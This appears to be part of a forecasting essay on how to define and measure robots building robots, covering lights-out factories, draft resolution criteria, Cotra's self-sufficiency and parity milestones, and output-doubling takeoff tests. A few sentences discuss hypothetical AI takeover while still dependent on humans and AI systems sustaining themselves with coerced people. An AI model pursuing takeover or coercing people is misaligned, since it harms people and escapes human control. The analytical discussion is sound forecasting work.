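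The scenario assumes human engineers, managers and factory workers. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A question that treated a doubling time of under a year as proof that robots were building robots could resolve Yes with all those people still employed.

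## What counts as an automated factory

Output figures don't show whether people or robots did the work, so resolving a question about robots building robots requires evidence from inside factories. "Fully automated" doesn't help much, because a factory involves many kinds of work and the phrase doesn't specify which must be done without people.

### Drawing the boundary

Take an invented plant where robots put gearboxes together all night with nobody on the floor. Whether it is fully automated depends on which activities a question includes:

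- assembly, which the robots do
- material handling, if a driver unloads metal castings each morning and stacks them where the robots can reach
- inspection, if someone measures a sample of the finished gearboxes
- maintenance, if technicians replace worn grippers on Saturdays
- changeovers, if a crew resets the line whenever the model changes
- remote supervision, if a person in another city frees a robot that gets stuck
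- suppliers, if workers elsewhere cast and machine the parts.

Published definitions differ on how much human involvement an automated factory can have. Under what Assembly Magazine calls the pure definition, human hands never touch the product. Telematics Wire's *Dark factories in China may roll out cars* first describes a factory that can operate "without human presence", but then describes production with "minimal human intervention". It lists inspection and logistics among the robots' jobs, but not maintenance or changeovers.

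The same plant can count as automated under one of these definitions and not under another. If fifty technicians are in the gearbox plant but never touch a gearbox, the plant passes the hands test and fails the presence test. If remote operators steer every robot, the plant passes both tests, although people are doing the work.

The supplier boundary is the easiest to exploit. A company that can't automate a fiddly step can buy the part with that step already done. Its own plant then looks more automated, although no robot has learned anything and the same people may be doing the same job at another address. (Whole supply chains that run without people are a much stricter standard.)

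Gartner (2026), a business research firm, predicts that half of new warehouses in developed markets will be "human-optional" by 2030. But a human-optional warehouse could still be full of people, so a visitor couldn't tell whether it qualified.

### Plants described as lights-out

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is one that runs, wholly or in part, for some period with no workers present. The usual example is FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine-tool controllers. AMT, an American trade association, dates FANUC's lights-out production to 2001 in *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) and puts output at about 50 robots every 24 hours, with unsupervised runs of up to 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* repeats both numbers as "one estimate". It also quotes Jerry Perez, an executive at FANUC's American arm, who said the company's robots were making both robots and their motors.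 A FANUC vice president told Design World that the company turns off the heating and air conditioning too.

The numbers are probably old. Fifty robots a day is about 18,000 a year, or roughly 3% of the industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, which seems low for one of the world's largest robot makers. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, and it doesn't show how long a typical run lasts or how many people arrive when it ends. Design World describes production without humans, while *Lights-out manufacturing in 2026*, a blog post by another robot company, Standard Bots, describes "minimal human presence". Either description could be true of a site with a large staff of engineers and maintenance workers next to the unattended machines.

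A newer claim comes from gentic.news' *China's First Fully Automated Humanoid Robot Factory Goes Live in Foshan* (2026), which reports that a line in the southern Chinese city builds a humanoid about every 30 minutes and should make more than 10,000 a year. The article is labeled "AI-Generated", so it is weak evidence even for what the company said. At one robot every half hour, the line would make about 17,500 a year if it ran around the clock. It would need only 5,000 hours to make 10,000, or about two eight-hour shifts a day, six days a week. Breakdowns and a slow start could also explain the lower target, but the factory could meet it without running at night. The claim covers assembly but not who makes the joints and motors.

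Automation claims about car plants tend to cover individual workshops. A vice president of the Chinese carmaker Zeekr said that its welding shop, with more than 800 robots, achieves "almost complete" lights-out production. MotorBiscuit, which quotes him, adds that some tasks in the plant still need people and that true lights-out factories for electric cars aren't yet possible. SMM's *BAIC BJEV UBITECH integrate humanoid robots into NEV production* gives an automation rate of nearly 100% for the stamping and body shops at a plant of BAIC, another Chinese carmaker. Human Horizons claimed complete automation for body assembly and painting, according to I-Connect007.

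Stamping, welding and painting are the easy parts of car production to automate because they involve stiff metal and repeated movements, and robots have done them for decades. Final assembly, where the seats, cables and trim go in, is harder. Weber describes humanoids at Xiaomi's car factory taking nuts from an automatic feeder and placing them on a fixture for tightening. This is a useful skill, but the feeder makes the task easier by presenting the nuts one at a time.

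The question "Will a fully automated factory open before 2031?" would fail under either a loose or a strict definition of "fully automated". If some production process only has to run overnight with nobody present, FANUC met the definition about 25 years ago and ordinary machine shops meet it now. If no person may touch the product, repair a machine or make a part, no known plant qualifies. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) calls the lights-out factory "an aspiration rather than a universal reality", even though the consultancy's definition allows minimal human intervention. Without a stated definition, forecasters would mostly be guessing which one the question's administrators had in mind.

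### A car plant with only robots

The best-known recent forecast on the subject consists of two forecasts. In December 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that at least one carmaker would achieve "fully automated vehicle assembly" by 2030. Introducing a January article in the newsletter of the trade paper Automotive News, Gardner (2026) wrote that Gartner's Pedro Pacheco expected an American or Chinese carmaker to create a "100 percent assembly automation line" towards the end of the decade. Fabio Hölscher of Warburg Research thought it "not unrealistic" to expect the first fully dark car factory, where robots do everything, in China by 2030.

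An assembly line is only one part of a car factory. Pacheco suggested that displaced workers might move to maintenance, logistics, material handling and inspection, according to *Robot-only car factories could be here by 2030* (Mulach, 2026). So Gartner's milestone allows a plant with hundreds of employees, while Hölscher's doesn't seem to. The phrase "not unrealistic" is also much weaker than a prediction, since someone could use it for an event with a 20% chance.

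The retellings left out these differences. Carscoops described a factory "with no humans at all". According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *Experts Predict Fully Robotic Car Factories by 2030*, experts forecast factories that need no human labour. A question based on either would be far harder to satisfy than one based on Gartner's prediction.

Smy's *Car factory with only robots building cars could open by 2030* reports Gartner analyst Marco Sandrone's view that only wiring harnesses (the bundles of cables that run through a car) and interior components still lack full automation. But robot arms already fit seats and centre consoles at Hyundai's plant in Georgia, according to Axios' *Trump's manufacturing renaissance could mean more jobs for robots* (2025). Harnesses are probably harder to automate than interiors, because cables bend and tangle.

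Humanoids don't yet make much difference. Smy reports that one of Figure's robots loaded 90,000 parts at a BMW plant over 11 months and contributed to more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. In 2018, The Christian Science Monitor's *Automakers embrace robots that assist, not replace, human workers* described how carmakers were choosing robots that work beside people, after Musk had made grand promises about automating Tesla's factory in California.

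Gartner's forecast could become this question:

The question "Will a carmaker assemble 1,000 cars without production workers before 2031?" resolves Yes if, in any 30 consecutive days ending before 1 January 2031, one assembly line completes at least 1,000 passenger cars for sale and machines do all the work on each car, from the arrival of the painted body until the car is ready for delivery. People may maintain machines, bring parts to the line and inspect cars, but they may not fit, fasten, connect or adjust any part of a car, by hand or by remote control. Cars that people repaired before delivery do not count. The evidence must be a signed report by an outside engineering inspector who had access to the line and its repair records. If no such report appears by 30 June 2031, the question resolves No.

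The boundary follows Gartner's. Parts from suppliers may arrive in any state, so a carmaker could pass by buying complete interiors. A stricter writer could list the parts that must be installed separately, starting with the wiring harness. The rule on repairs matters because a carmaker could otherwise send every car to a back room where people plug in the last connectors. The 1,000-car requirement excludes a single car built for a video, and "before 2031" avoids the doubt over whether "by 2030" includes 2030.

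Defaulting to No is normally risky for events inside private buildings. The risk is small here because a carmaker that had automated a factory would want everyone to know. False claims are the bigger danger, so the question requires an inspector.

Hölscher's version, the dark factory, needs its own question, which would add stamping, welding, painting, logistics and inspection to the list and allow nobody on the production floor. If both questions used the same volume and period, any plant that passed this harder test would also pass the easier one, so giving the dark factory a higher probability would be a mistake. Comparing the two forecasts would show how much forecasters think the remaining jobs matter.

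### What an outsider could measure

Four measures could replace the phrase "fully automated":

| Measure | How it can mislead | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps automated | The company decides what one step is | Only by auditing the line |
| Days without a person on the floor | It leaves out remote operators and the workers who come in between runs | Only with entry records or an inspector |
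| Labour hours per unit | It falls when a company buys more finished parts | Only if the company publishes its hours |
| Staff per unit of output | It falls as factories get bigger | Roughly, from published headcounts and output |

The share of steps done by robots is the weakest measure of automation. Suppose robots do 95 of the 100 steps on a line, but the other five take half of all the working time. The company can still advertise 95% automation, and it can raise the figure by splitting one robot weld into ten steps.

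Requiring a factory to run for days without people is a looser test than it sounds, because the labour can be done afterwards. A plant could make 50 robots a day for 30 days with nobody inside, then need 100 people for a 40-hour week to service machines and restock parts. That is 4,000 hours of labour for 1,500 robots, or about 2.7 hours each. A second plant that makes 50 robots a day with five people always on duty uses less labour, 2.4 hours per robot, even though it never runs unattended.

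Labour hours per unit is the measure closest to what the industrial explosion hypothesis needs, but companies have little reason to publish it. Staff per unit is a rough substitute that outsiders can often calculate. According to Denain and Rivière, Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its RoboFab plant and aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is 100 hours per robot, or 167 if the true capacity is about 60% of the target, as Denain and Rivière suspect. The plant currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so a question should use actual output, not the target.

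A fall in labor hours per robot doesn't prove that robots have replaced people. Larger factories and simpler designs could cut the hours from 100 to 10 without any new kind of automation. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, which works out to 8 to 24 hours per robot, and they assume ordinary human workers throughout. A threshold therefore has to be well below 8 hours to be much evidence that robots are doing the work.

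Outsourced parts are harder to correct for. One remedy is to divide staff by value added, which is a factory's sales minus what it pays for parts and materials. A plant that bought ready-made arms and legs would have fewer workers but also less value added, so outsourcing would improve its score less. But value added changes with prices, and companies usually report it for the whole business, if at all. For a forecasting question, the better compromise is probably to measure staff per unit and list the parts the site must make itself.

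### Robots building robots

The phrase "robots building robots" can loosely describe ordinary manufacturing. Denain and Rivière note that robotic arms already help make other robots, and FANUC's executives have used almost the same phrase for decades. In its strict sense, the phrase means Forethought's second stage, in which machines do all the physical work.

The amount of human work left in each robot matters more than whether robots take part. Suppose a robot takes *h* hours of human labour to make, and a company has *N* workers who each work 2,000 hours a year. However many robots it installs, it can make at most

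2,000 · *N* / *h*

robots a year. With 500 workers and *h* at 100, that is 10,000. Adding robots that do more of the same steps doesn't raise the limit. Only reducing *h* does, and the limit disappears only when *h* reaches zero. If *h* falls from 100 to 10, the same workers can make ten times as many robots, and at 1 hour a hundred times as many. The loop that Forethought describes would therefore strengthen gradually, and a threshold ladder on *h* could follow it.

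Here is one rung:

> *Will a factory make 10,000 robots in a year with fewer than 20 workers before 2033?*
>
> This question resolves Yes if an independent auditor confirms that one site made at least 10,000 humanoid robots or industrial robot arms in a calendar year before 2033, using fewer than 40,000 hours of human work (20 full-time workers). Hours spent on production, material handling, inspection, maintenance, changeovers and remote operation all count, no matter who employs the workers. The site must assemble the robots' joints as well as the finished robots. If no auditor's report appears by 31 December 2033, the question resolves No.

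That allows 4 hours per robot, half the lowest figure in Denain and Rivière's estimate. This is a demanding limit. At the Foshan line's rate of one robot every 30 minutes, each person on duty adds half an hour of labour to every robot, so the line could have no more than seven people on duty on average. A plant with twenty people on duty could easily call itself fully automated.

The machines doing the work need not resemble the robots they make, because conveyors and fixed arms would remove the same limit on output as humanoid workers would. The question also excludes suppliers' workers. A site that assembles joints may still buy its bearings, chips and reducers from factories that employ many people, and the same limit would then apply to those factories. A Yes would show that one stage of production no longer needed many workers, and further questions would have to cover the others.

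### A $500 billion robot project

The one question about money in the Epoch AI series asks whether some organisation or government will "launch a $500 billion project aimed at scaling robot manufacturing" by the end of 2030. In October 2026, the Metaculus community forecast was 60%, from 21 forecasters. Real announcements show how much the answer depends on the words "launch", "project" and "aimed at".

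The sum matches the $500 billion headline figure for Stargate, the plan for American data centres that President Trump announced in January 2025 with OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies put the up-front investment at $100 billion, according to Goldman (2025), and Sherwood News later reported that it was still unclear how they would raise the rest. A similar robot project could count as launched when it was announced or only once someone had committed the money.

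SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, has tried to interest partners in a $1 trillion complex in Arizona that would make AI-powered robots. The project is code-named Crystal Land, and Wingfield sees many reasons to doubt that it will happen (*Why SoftBank's Robots-in-the-Desert Project Could Be a Mirage*). ConstructConnect's *$1 Trillion Project Crystal Land Emerges as Potential Construction Megaproject* calls it a pitch. A pitch to partners shouldn't count as a launch, but a press conference with a president might, even if the project's financing were no firmer.

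Chinese state funds are hard to classify because they cover more than robots. A $138 billion venture fund covers robotics, AI and other technologies, according to Fortune (2025), and even the whole fund is below the threshold. China has also authorised $1.6 trillion in "guidance funds", which mix public and private capital. That is more than three times the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Restoring U.S. Leadership in Manufacturing* describes it as money for scaling up manufacturing in general. Whether such a fund is "aimed at" robots would depend on how its managers divided it.

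Resolution can also depend on who makes the announcement. On Manifold's *Will the Chinese government announce a equivalent AI project to Stargate*, the creator decided that a privately funded project would count if the Chinese Communist Party announced it, and that a private announcement would not count if the party said nothing within a week. The Metaculus title covers any organisation or state, but it doesn't specify whether ten companies with $50 billion each count as one project.

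Even a clear Yes wouldn't show much about automation. Hyundai's Georgia plant cost $7.6 billion. If each of the 20 large factories in Denain and Rivière's scenario cost the same, they would come to about $150 billion, under a third of the threshold, and would still need tens of thousands of workers. The other $350 billion could go to suppliers, mines and power stations that also employ people. A project of this size would show that investors or a government expected enormous demand for robots, but they could be wrong.

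A funded factory also takes time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new one takes six to nine months at best in China, and two years or more in most Western countries. A project launched in December 2030 would therefore resolve the question Yes before it had made any robots.

A No would be just as hard to interpret, because many companies could expand at once without a joint project, and if robots made robots cheaply, the industry could grow quickly on much less than $500 billion. A question about money actually spent, such as the total capital expenditure that a fixed list of robot makers reports in audited accounts, would be easier to settle. It would still need a separate measure, such as labour hours per robot, to show whether people or robots were doing the work.

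## Milestones defined by removing the humans

Labour hours per robot measure how much work people still do, but they don't show whether the machines could operate without it. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed a milestone for AI as a whole and a scale of three thresholds for any sector. Both address this independence by imagining that the people are gone.

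### A self-sufficient AI population

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, factories, power stations and robots that people had left behind.

To do so, the machines would have to maintain the power supply and replace whatever wore out. They could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Over centuries they would also have to replace scarce materials and survive rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

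Her definition covers deployment as well as ability. AI systems that knew how to maintain power stations might still fail if people were doing that work and there were too few robots to take over. Cotra considers this an advantage. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she argues that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work, and that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks will add a couple of years at most. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) expects slower change and argues that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Two people could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still disagree about this milestone.

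Self-sufficiency is also different from the onset of an industrial explosion, because its definition sets no minimum growth rate. An AI population that doubled once a century would qualify as self-sufficient. Output could grow very fast in Forethought's first stage, where AI systems direct human workers, but those systems would not be self-sufficient, because every factory would stop if the workers died.

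### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) applies the same idea to one sector at a time. Cotra had earlier defined AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% after the leading AI company fired its whole technical staff. She admits that 25% is arbitrary, and her new scale has more natural thresholds.

A sector reaches adequacy when its machines could produce at least some output without any people. It reaches parity when losing its AI systems would reduce output more than losing its people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

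A hypothetical robot industry might move along the scale as follows. "People alone" means people with ordinary machinery but no AI, and the figures are robots per year.

| Stage | People and AI | AI alone | People alone | Loss without people | Loss without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 100,000 | 0 | 80,000 | 100% | 20% |
| Adequacy | 150,000 | 3,000 | 80,000 | 98% | 47% |
| Parity | 400,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | 70% | 75% |
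| Supremacy | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 | 100,000 | a 5% gain | 95% |

The two losses can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra's example is farming. Without machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90%, but without people they would fall by 100%, so farming hasn't reached adequacy.

Let *B* be the output of people and AI together, *A* the output of AI alone and *P* the output of people alone. Adequacy means *A* > 0, parity means *A* > *P*, and supremacy means *A* > *B*. Statistical offices can record only *B*, and neither adequacy nor parity depends on *B*.

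Parity also depends on what counts as taking away the AI. In AI research, this is fairly clear. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes it more precise by comparing the loss of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020. In chip making, a looser reading would take away every automated machine. Nobody can make modern chips by hand, so *P* would be zero and the industry would reach parity on the same day as adequacy. On Redwood Research's reading, people would keep the machinery of 2020, which made plenty of chips, so parity would come much later.

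Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. According to Redwood Research, her median dates for parity are early 2030 for research and mid-2032 for production. Redwood Research's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, but the 2034 date is for a harder milestone that includes the ability to win wars.

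Any sector at parity has also reached adequacy, since *A* can't exceed *P* without exceeding zero. Cotra's median for production adequacy should therefore be mid-2032 or earlier, yet she gives self-sufficient AI about even odds by 2036. These forecasts can be consistent, because adequacy requires only a little output, while self-sufficiency requires growth that can continue indefinitely. Even so, a small change in what must happen after the people leave seems to move the date by about four years. Cotra warns that, for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of the time remaining.

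According to Planned Obsolescence, once AI reaches supremacy in AI production, people would be worse than useless for almost any physical goal with a measurable outcome. Cotra places this well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient.

### The case for imagining everyone gone

These definitions are attractive mainly because they are hard to water down. Cotra avoids the term "artificial general intelligence" because people can easily stretch it. For example, OpenAI defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", and one commentator claimed that the model Claude Opus 4.5 basically met that definition. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting.

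People may dismiss even a sharper test once a machine passes it. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require real intelligence, a computer passes it, and people decide that the task never needed intelligence, as they did with chess. It is hard to imagine people dismissing a milestone like a civilisation of machines outliving humanity that way. A company also couldn't meet that milestone with one good video, as it could with many of the robot tasks in forecasting questions.

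Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI is also concrete enough to reveal disagreements. Two people can both accept a claim about "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining different worlds. Cotra expects many people who think AI is already generally intelligent to find her forecast of self-sufficiency absurd, and she counts this in the definition's favor.

She also has a professional reason, since she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But they could take control while still depending on people for physical work, so she doesn't assume the world is safe from takeover until they are self-sufficient.

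### A test that nobody will run

The criteria for self-sufficiency, adequacy and parity are all counterfactual, meaning they depend on what would happen in a situation that nobody brings about. Tetlock's clairvoyant can see everything that will happen, but to answer these questions she would have to know what would have happened in a different world. Only the actual disappearance of humans would settle whether AI is self-sufficient, and then nobody would be left to resolve the question.

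Cotra acknowledges that we won't easily notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because nobody would hand the work over to systems that could barely do it. In April 2026 she thought AI research probably hadn't reached that point, but she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had. The problem would be worse in manufacturing. In the invented robot industry, a company that tested for adequacy by sending everyone home would lose 98% of its output.

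She expects an ambiguous period for self-sufficient AI. AI systems would do most of the research and many robots would be at work, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and it would be unclear how replaceable they were. If that period lasted from 2032 to 2038, two informed people could not be expected to agree on the answer to a question with a 2035 deadline.

Supremacy is easier to observe because employers would gain from removing people if robots worked better without them, so some company would probably try it. Cotra defines supremacy by productivity rather than output, and her chess example is about games won per dollar. A factory that dismissed its staff, lost 5% of its output and halved its costs would therefore pass a test of productivity, though it would fail one of output.

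All these definitions also need a specified time period. FANUC's unsupervised runs of up to 30 days would count as adequacy if the test lasted a month. Cotra expected AI research to stop within weeks if people were removed, which suggests she has a longer test in mind, but she sets no period for adequacy.

### The exchange with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra repeated that self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robotics for the newsletter Understanding AI, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median was fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

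Lee's main reason is that physical technology has been slow to spread even when it works. About six years earlier, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's small delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still uncommon. The hardware worked fine, so Lee suspects that engineering work, repairs and thin profit margins slowed their spread. He also expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

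Cotra replied that today's humanoids may be held back mostly by their "brains", in which case better AI would make the existing bodies useful. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. He accepted that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he didn't think anyone could predict when robots would become durable and easy to repair.

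The forecast depends on when the trend starts. If production doubled every year from 1,000, as in Cotra's example, it would take almost 17 years to reach 100 million a year, which is within Lee's range. If it continued to quadruple each year from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, as on Denain and Rivière's trend, it would pass 100 million in 2032, close to Cotra's date for production parity. Cotra and Lee disagree more about whether to count machines used for shows and research than about how to extrapolate the trend.

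Lee also raised the problem of tacit knowledge, meaning skills that nobody has written down. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, even with the machines and textbooks intact. Cotra replied that companies would have trained AI systems on those skills because it would be profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee agreed that companies would push to automate chip production, but he suspected that most of the routine work in chip plants was already automated.

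Cotra and Lee both said that over the next two or three years they would watch how many humanoids companies made and how good they were. Cotra also wanted to see robot hands improve, and said that stagnation in general-purpose robotics would make her expect the robot route to take longer. She leaves open another route, in which very capable AI designs tiny self-copying machines. Lee would pay particular attention to cost and ease of repair. Beyond that, they disagreed about which evidence matters most.

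Lee treats humanoids as the signal because he expects the cheapest form of automation to still include people. A robot bolted to the floor might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries parts to it and fixes it. To expand, the company would then add both robots and people. He would therefore take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role. If companies were putting humanoids directly into a growing share of jobs, he could imagine the share reaching 100% after a decade or so.

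Cotra wants someone to map the AI supply chain, count the people it needs to sustain an AI population of a given size, and track that number over time, whatever kind of robot does the work. She guesses it is tens of millions today. The number matters to her because AI systems that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might get by with volunteers or people they had coerced.

She had in mind almost fully automated factories where people do the leftover tasks. Lee didn't believe thousands of people could be enough, because those tasks are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile has one job that its robots can't do, somebody has to be at that mine.

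### Stand-ins that an outsider could check

Lee's signal is the easier of the two to observe, since several firms already publish humanoid shipments. But according to Counterpoint, shipments in the first half of 2026 were mostly for entertainment and research, so they don't show humanoids taking over jobs. Shipment counts also don't measure durability, which is Lee's main worry. If each humanoid lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would require making 5.2 billion a year. A better question would be how many humanoids are still working in named industries a year after delivery, but nobody publishes that number yet.

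A low count would be poor evidence too, since robots on wheels could replace the people who carry parts. Lee does allow for one kind of substitution, because he thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the machines around them.

Cotra's number is closer to the hypothesis, but it is also counterfactual. It is the number of people the supply chain needs, while statistics record only how many it employs. If chip output rose tenfold while the labour per chip fell by four-fifths, employment would double even though the machines needed people less. The number also depends on where the supply chain ends. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that chips also need mines and logistics, which are hard to separate from the rest of the economy.

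Measuring staff per unit of output would correct for growth. Suppose the AI supply chain needs 20 million people today. Automating 99% of their work would leave 200,000, still far more than the thousands that Cotra asked about. To reach 1,000 in ten years, the workforce would have to halve roughly every eight months. If staff per chip and per unit of electricity had barely changed by 2029, that would be good evidence against the robot route to her ten-year forecast, unless the decline came very suddenly at the end.

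A fall in staff per unit of output would be weaker evidence that a plant can run without people than a test that removes them. Because of tacit knowledge, a plant with 50 experts may depend on its staff more completely than a plant with 5,000 people who move boxes. If both plants had the same output, the first would have one-hundredth of the staff per unit, yet removing the people would stop both.

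*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a page on LessWrong, says 500 humanoid robots form "a viable body production system" if they can make more than 500 robots, plus the factory and its machines, before any of them wears out. An inspector could count the robots that went in and those that came out. If each robot lasts four years, the 500 would have to make more than 125 robots a year and rebuild the factory as well.

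The result would depend on which parts the site bought ready-made, as with any automated factory. The test would also need a rule against human help. A company could run it at one site without sending a whole industry's workers home, which makes it more realistic than any experiment in Cotra's definitions, but the company would have to build the site specifically for the test.

Strikes, lockdowns and evacuations are natural experiments in operating without people, but they rarely remove everyone. Managers and temporary workers may run the machines during a strike, and a lockdown may exempt essential staff or leave them living on the site. Output under those conditions could be far higher than it would be with nobody there.

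A two-day walkout could understate what the machines can do without people. Staff may shut them down for safety before an evacuation, which would cut output to zero whatever the machines could have done. Robots might also be able to take over the missing jobs if someone first reassigned them. Redwood Research's definition of physical parity allows for this by including a brief period of adaptation, which a two-day walkout doesn't provide. A walkout could also overstate the machines' independence, because a factory can run for a while on parts that people delivered the week before.

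A long closure would be more informative than a short one, and its later weeks more informative than its early ones. A platform could therefore ask a conditional question: if a strike or closure keeps everybody out of a robot factory for 30 days, with no remote operators, will the factory make at least a tenth of its usual output in the last 15 days? Administrators would annul the question if no such closure happened. Unlike questions that can only resolve Yes or be annulled, this one wouldn't reward exaggerated forecasts, because annulment would depend on the closure and not on the answer.

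Such closures may become rarer as automation makes them more informative. A strike works by stopping production, so workers at a plant that could run without them would have little reason to walk out. The owner would also have to publish output for those 15 days, and a company in a labour dispute may prefer to claim that everything is running normally.

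## Detecting the onset in output statistics

A closure would test one factory, and only if the owner published its output. Statistical offices publish the output of whole countries, regardless of what individual companies disclose. Robots that built robots on a large scale should eventually affect those figures, and several people have written forecasting questions and bets based on them. Resolving the questions that mention robots depends heavily on somebody's opinion, but the purely numerical ones would count growth from any cause.

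### A market on the explosion itself

Manifold's *Industrial Explosion before 2040?* is the most direct attempt to turn the onset into a forecasting question. It resolves Yes if there is "strong evidence" that an industrial explosion has begun before 1 January 2040. The creator describes a loop in which output grows at "historically unprecedented rates, plausibly driven by AI and robotics", earlier machines make most of the new machines, and experts see a new industrial regime. Careful readers could interpret the wording of each condition differently.

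| Condition | Words that call for judgement | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output per person rises 3 to 10 times within about ten years | "on the order of", "very large bloc" | Whether 2.8 times is enough, and whether one country is a bloc |
| Growth beats every earlier industrialisation | "significantly higher", "more sustained" | By how much, and for how long |
| Machines build and run the new capacity | "a large share", "most of the crucial work" | Which work is crucial |
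| Factories supply the next factories | "obvious feedback loop", "isolated pockets" | How many linked factories make a loop |
| AI and robotics are the main cause | "major analyses", "the bulk" | Whom to believe if the analyses disagree |
| Experts agree that a new era has begun | "serious sources", "largely agree" | Who is an expert |

The market's creator will judge all this alone, and says the details need not hold "to the letter" if the overall picture is clear. The market's definition requires only that AI and robotics "plausibly" drive the growth, but a later condition requires major analyses to attribute most of the growth to them. To do that, analysts would have to estimate how much industry would have grown without AI and robotics.

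The numbers in the table's first row are less demanding than they look. Tripling in ten years takes growth of 11.6% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 26%. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades with human workers. The creator rules out catch-up growth for this reason, but one bloc still only has to outgrow earlier "global" episodes, and a single region can easily grow faster than a world average.

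The dates also conflict. Output growing at 30% a year takes more than four years to triple, so an explosion that began in 2037 would be "underway" by 2040 but would fail the condition on scale.

On 7 February 2026 the market stood at 60%, but only three people had traded, so that figure is weak evidence about industry in 2040. Unlike the purely numerical tests, though, the market's question covers who makes the factory equipment.

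### One authoritative analysis

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the household-robot question, also wrote Manifold's *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2035?* It resolves Yes if machines generate at least 90% of gross world product, the value of all final goods and services produced worldwide in a year. The evidence can be "at least one authoritative economic analysis or high-quality scholarly article". On 9 May 2026, 85 traders put the chance at 21%.

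No statistical office records the share of output that machines generate, so official data cannot directly show whether it has reached ninety per cent. Machines and people make most things together. As in Cotra's farming example, removing either can eliminate nearly all the output, so an economist could defend almost any split between them.

The criteria also count value that machines merely "facilitate". Computers, payment networks and power-station controls arguably already facilitate most of the world's output, and they fit the definition of a machine, which covers any automated system that works "without continuous human intervention".

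Another condition is that the value the machines' owners capture "also contributes to this 90% threshold". This could mean that owners must receive 90% of world income, or that their income is added to what the machines produce. Adding them would count some value twice. Requiring owners to receive 90% would be a strict test, because people's earnings from work would have to fall below a tenth of world income. It would also be fairly clear, because national accounts record wages.

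The words "authoritative", "high-quality" and "strong evidence" also leave the choice of source to the judge. One article is enough for a Yes even if fifty others contradict it, and economists will probably publish hundreds on automation before 2035. If machines reached 90% in the middle of 2034, a careful study would be unlikely to appear by the end of December, so the market would probably resolve No even though the event had happened. Asking about labour's share of income in a named dataset, with time for the data to come out, would remove most of these problems.

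### Which doubling comes first

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff, in which advanced AI gains influence gradually, as one where world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This criterion can be checked without judging causes or consulting experts. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had attached lengths of time to slow and fast takeoffs, but that people are generally vague about what has to happen within them.

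If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) puts world growth in 2025 at 2.9%, and at that rate output takes 24 years to double.

If a question asks whether output will double over four years before it doubles over one year, the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. If it only had to end before the one-year interval ends, nearly every takeoff would count as slow, including very abrupt ones. Suppose output grows by 3% a year and then suddenly starts to double every year. After about ten and a half months, output is twice what it was four years earlier, so the four-year doubling is complete about seven weeks before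 the first one-year doubling.

Gradual progress in AI can look abrupt in output statistics. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years while it was still too small a part of the economy to affect total output much. As an invented example, if AI produced 0.1% of world output at first and grew fivefold every year while everything else grew by 3%, total output would grow by about 3.4% in the first year, 4.9% in the second, 12% in the third and 44% in the fourth.

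| Year | World output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.1 | – |
| 1 | 103.5 | 3% |
| 2 | 108.6 | 5% |
| 3 | 121.8 | 12% |
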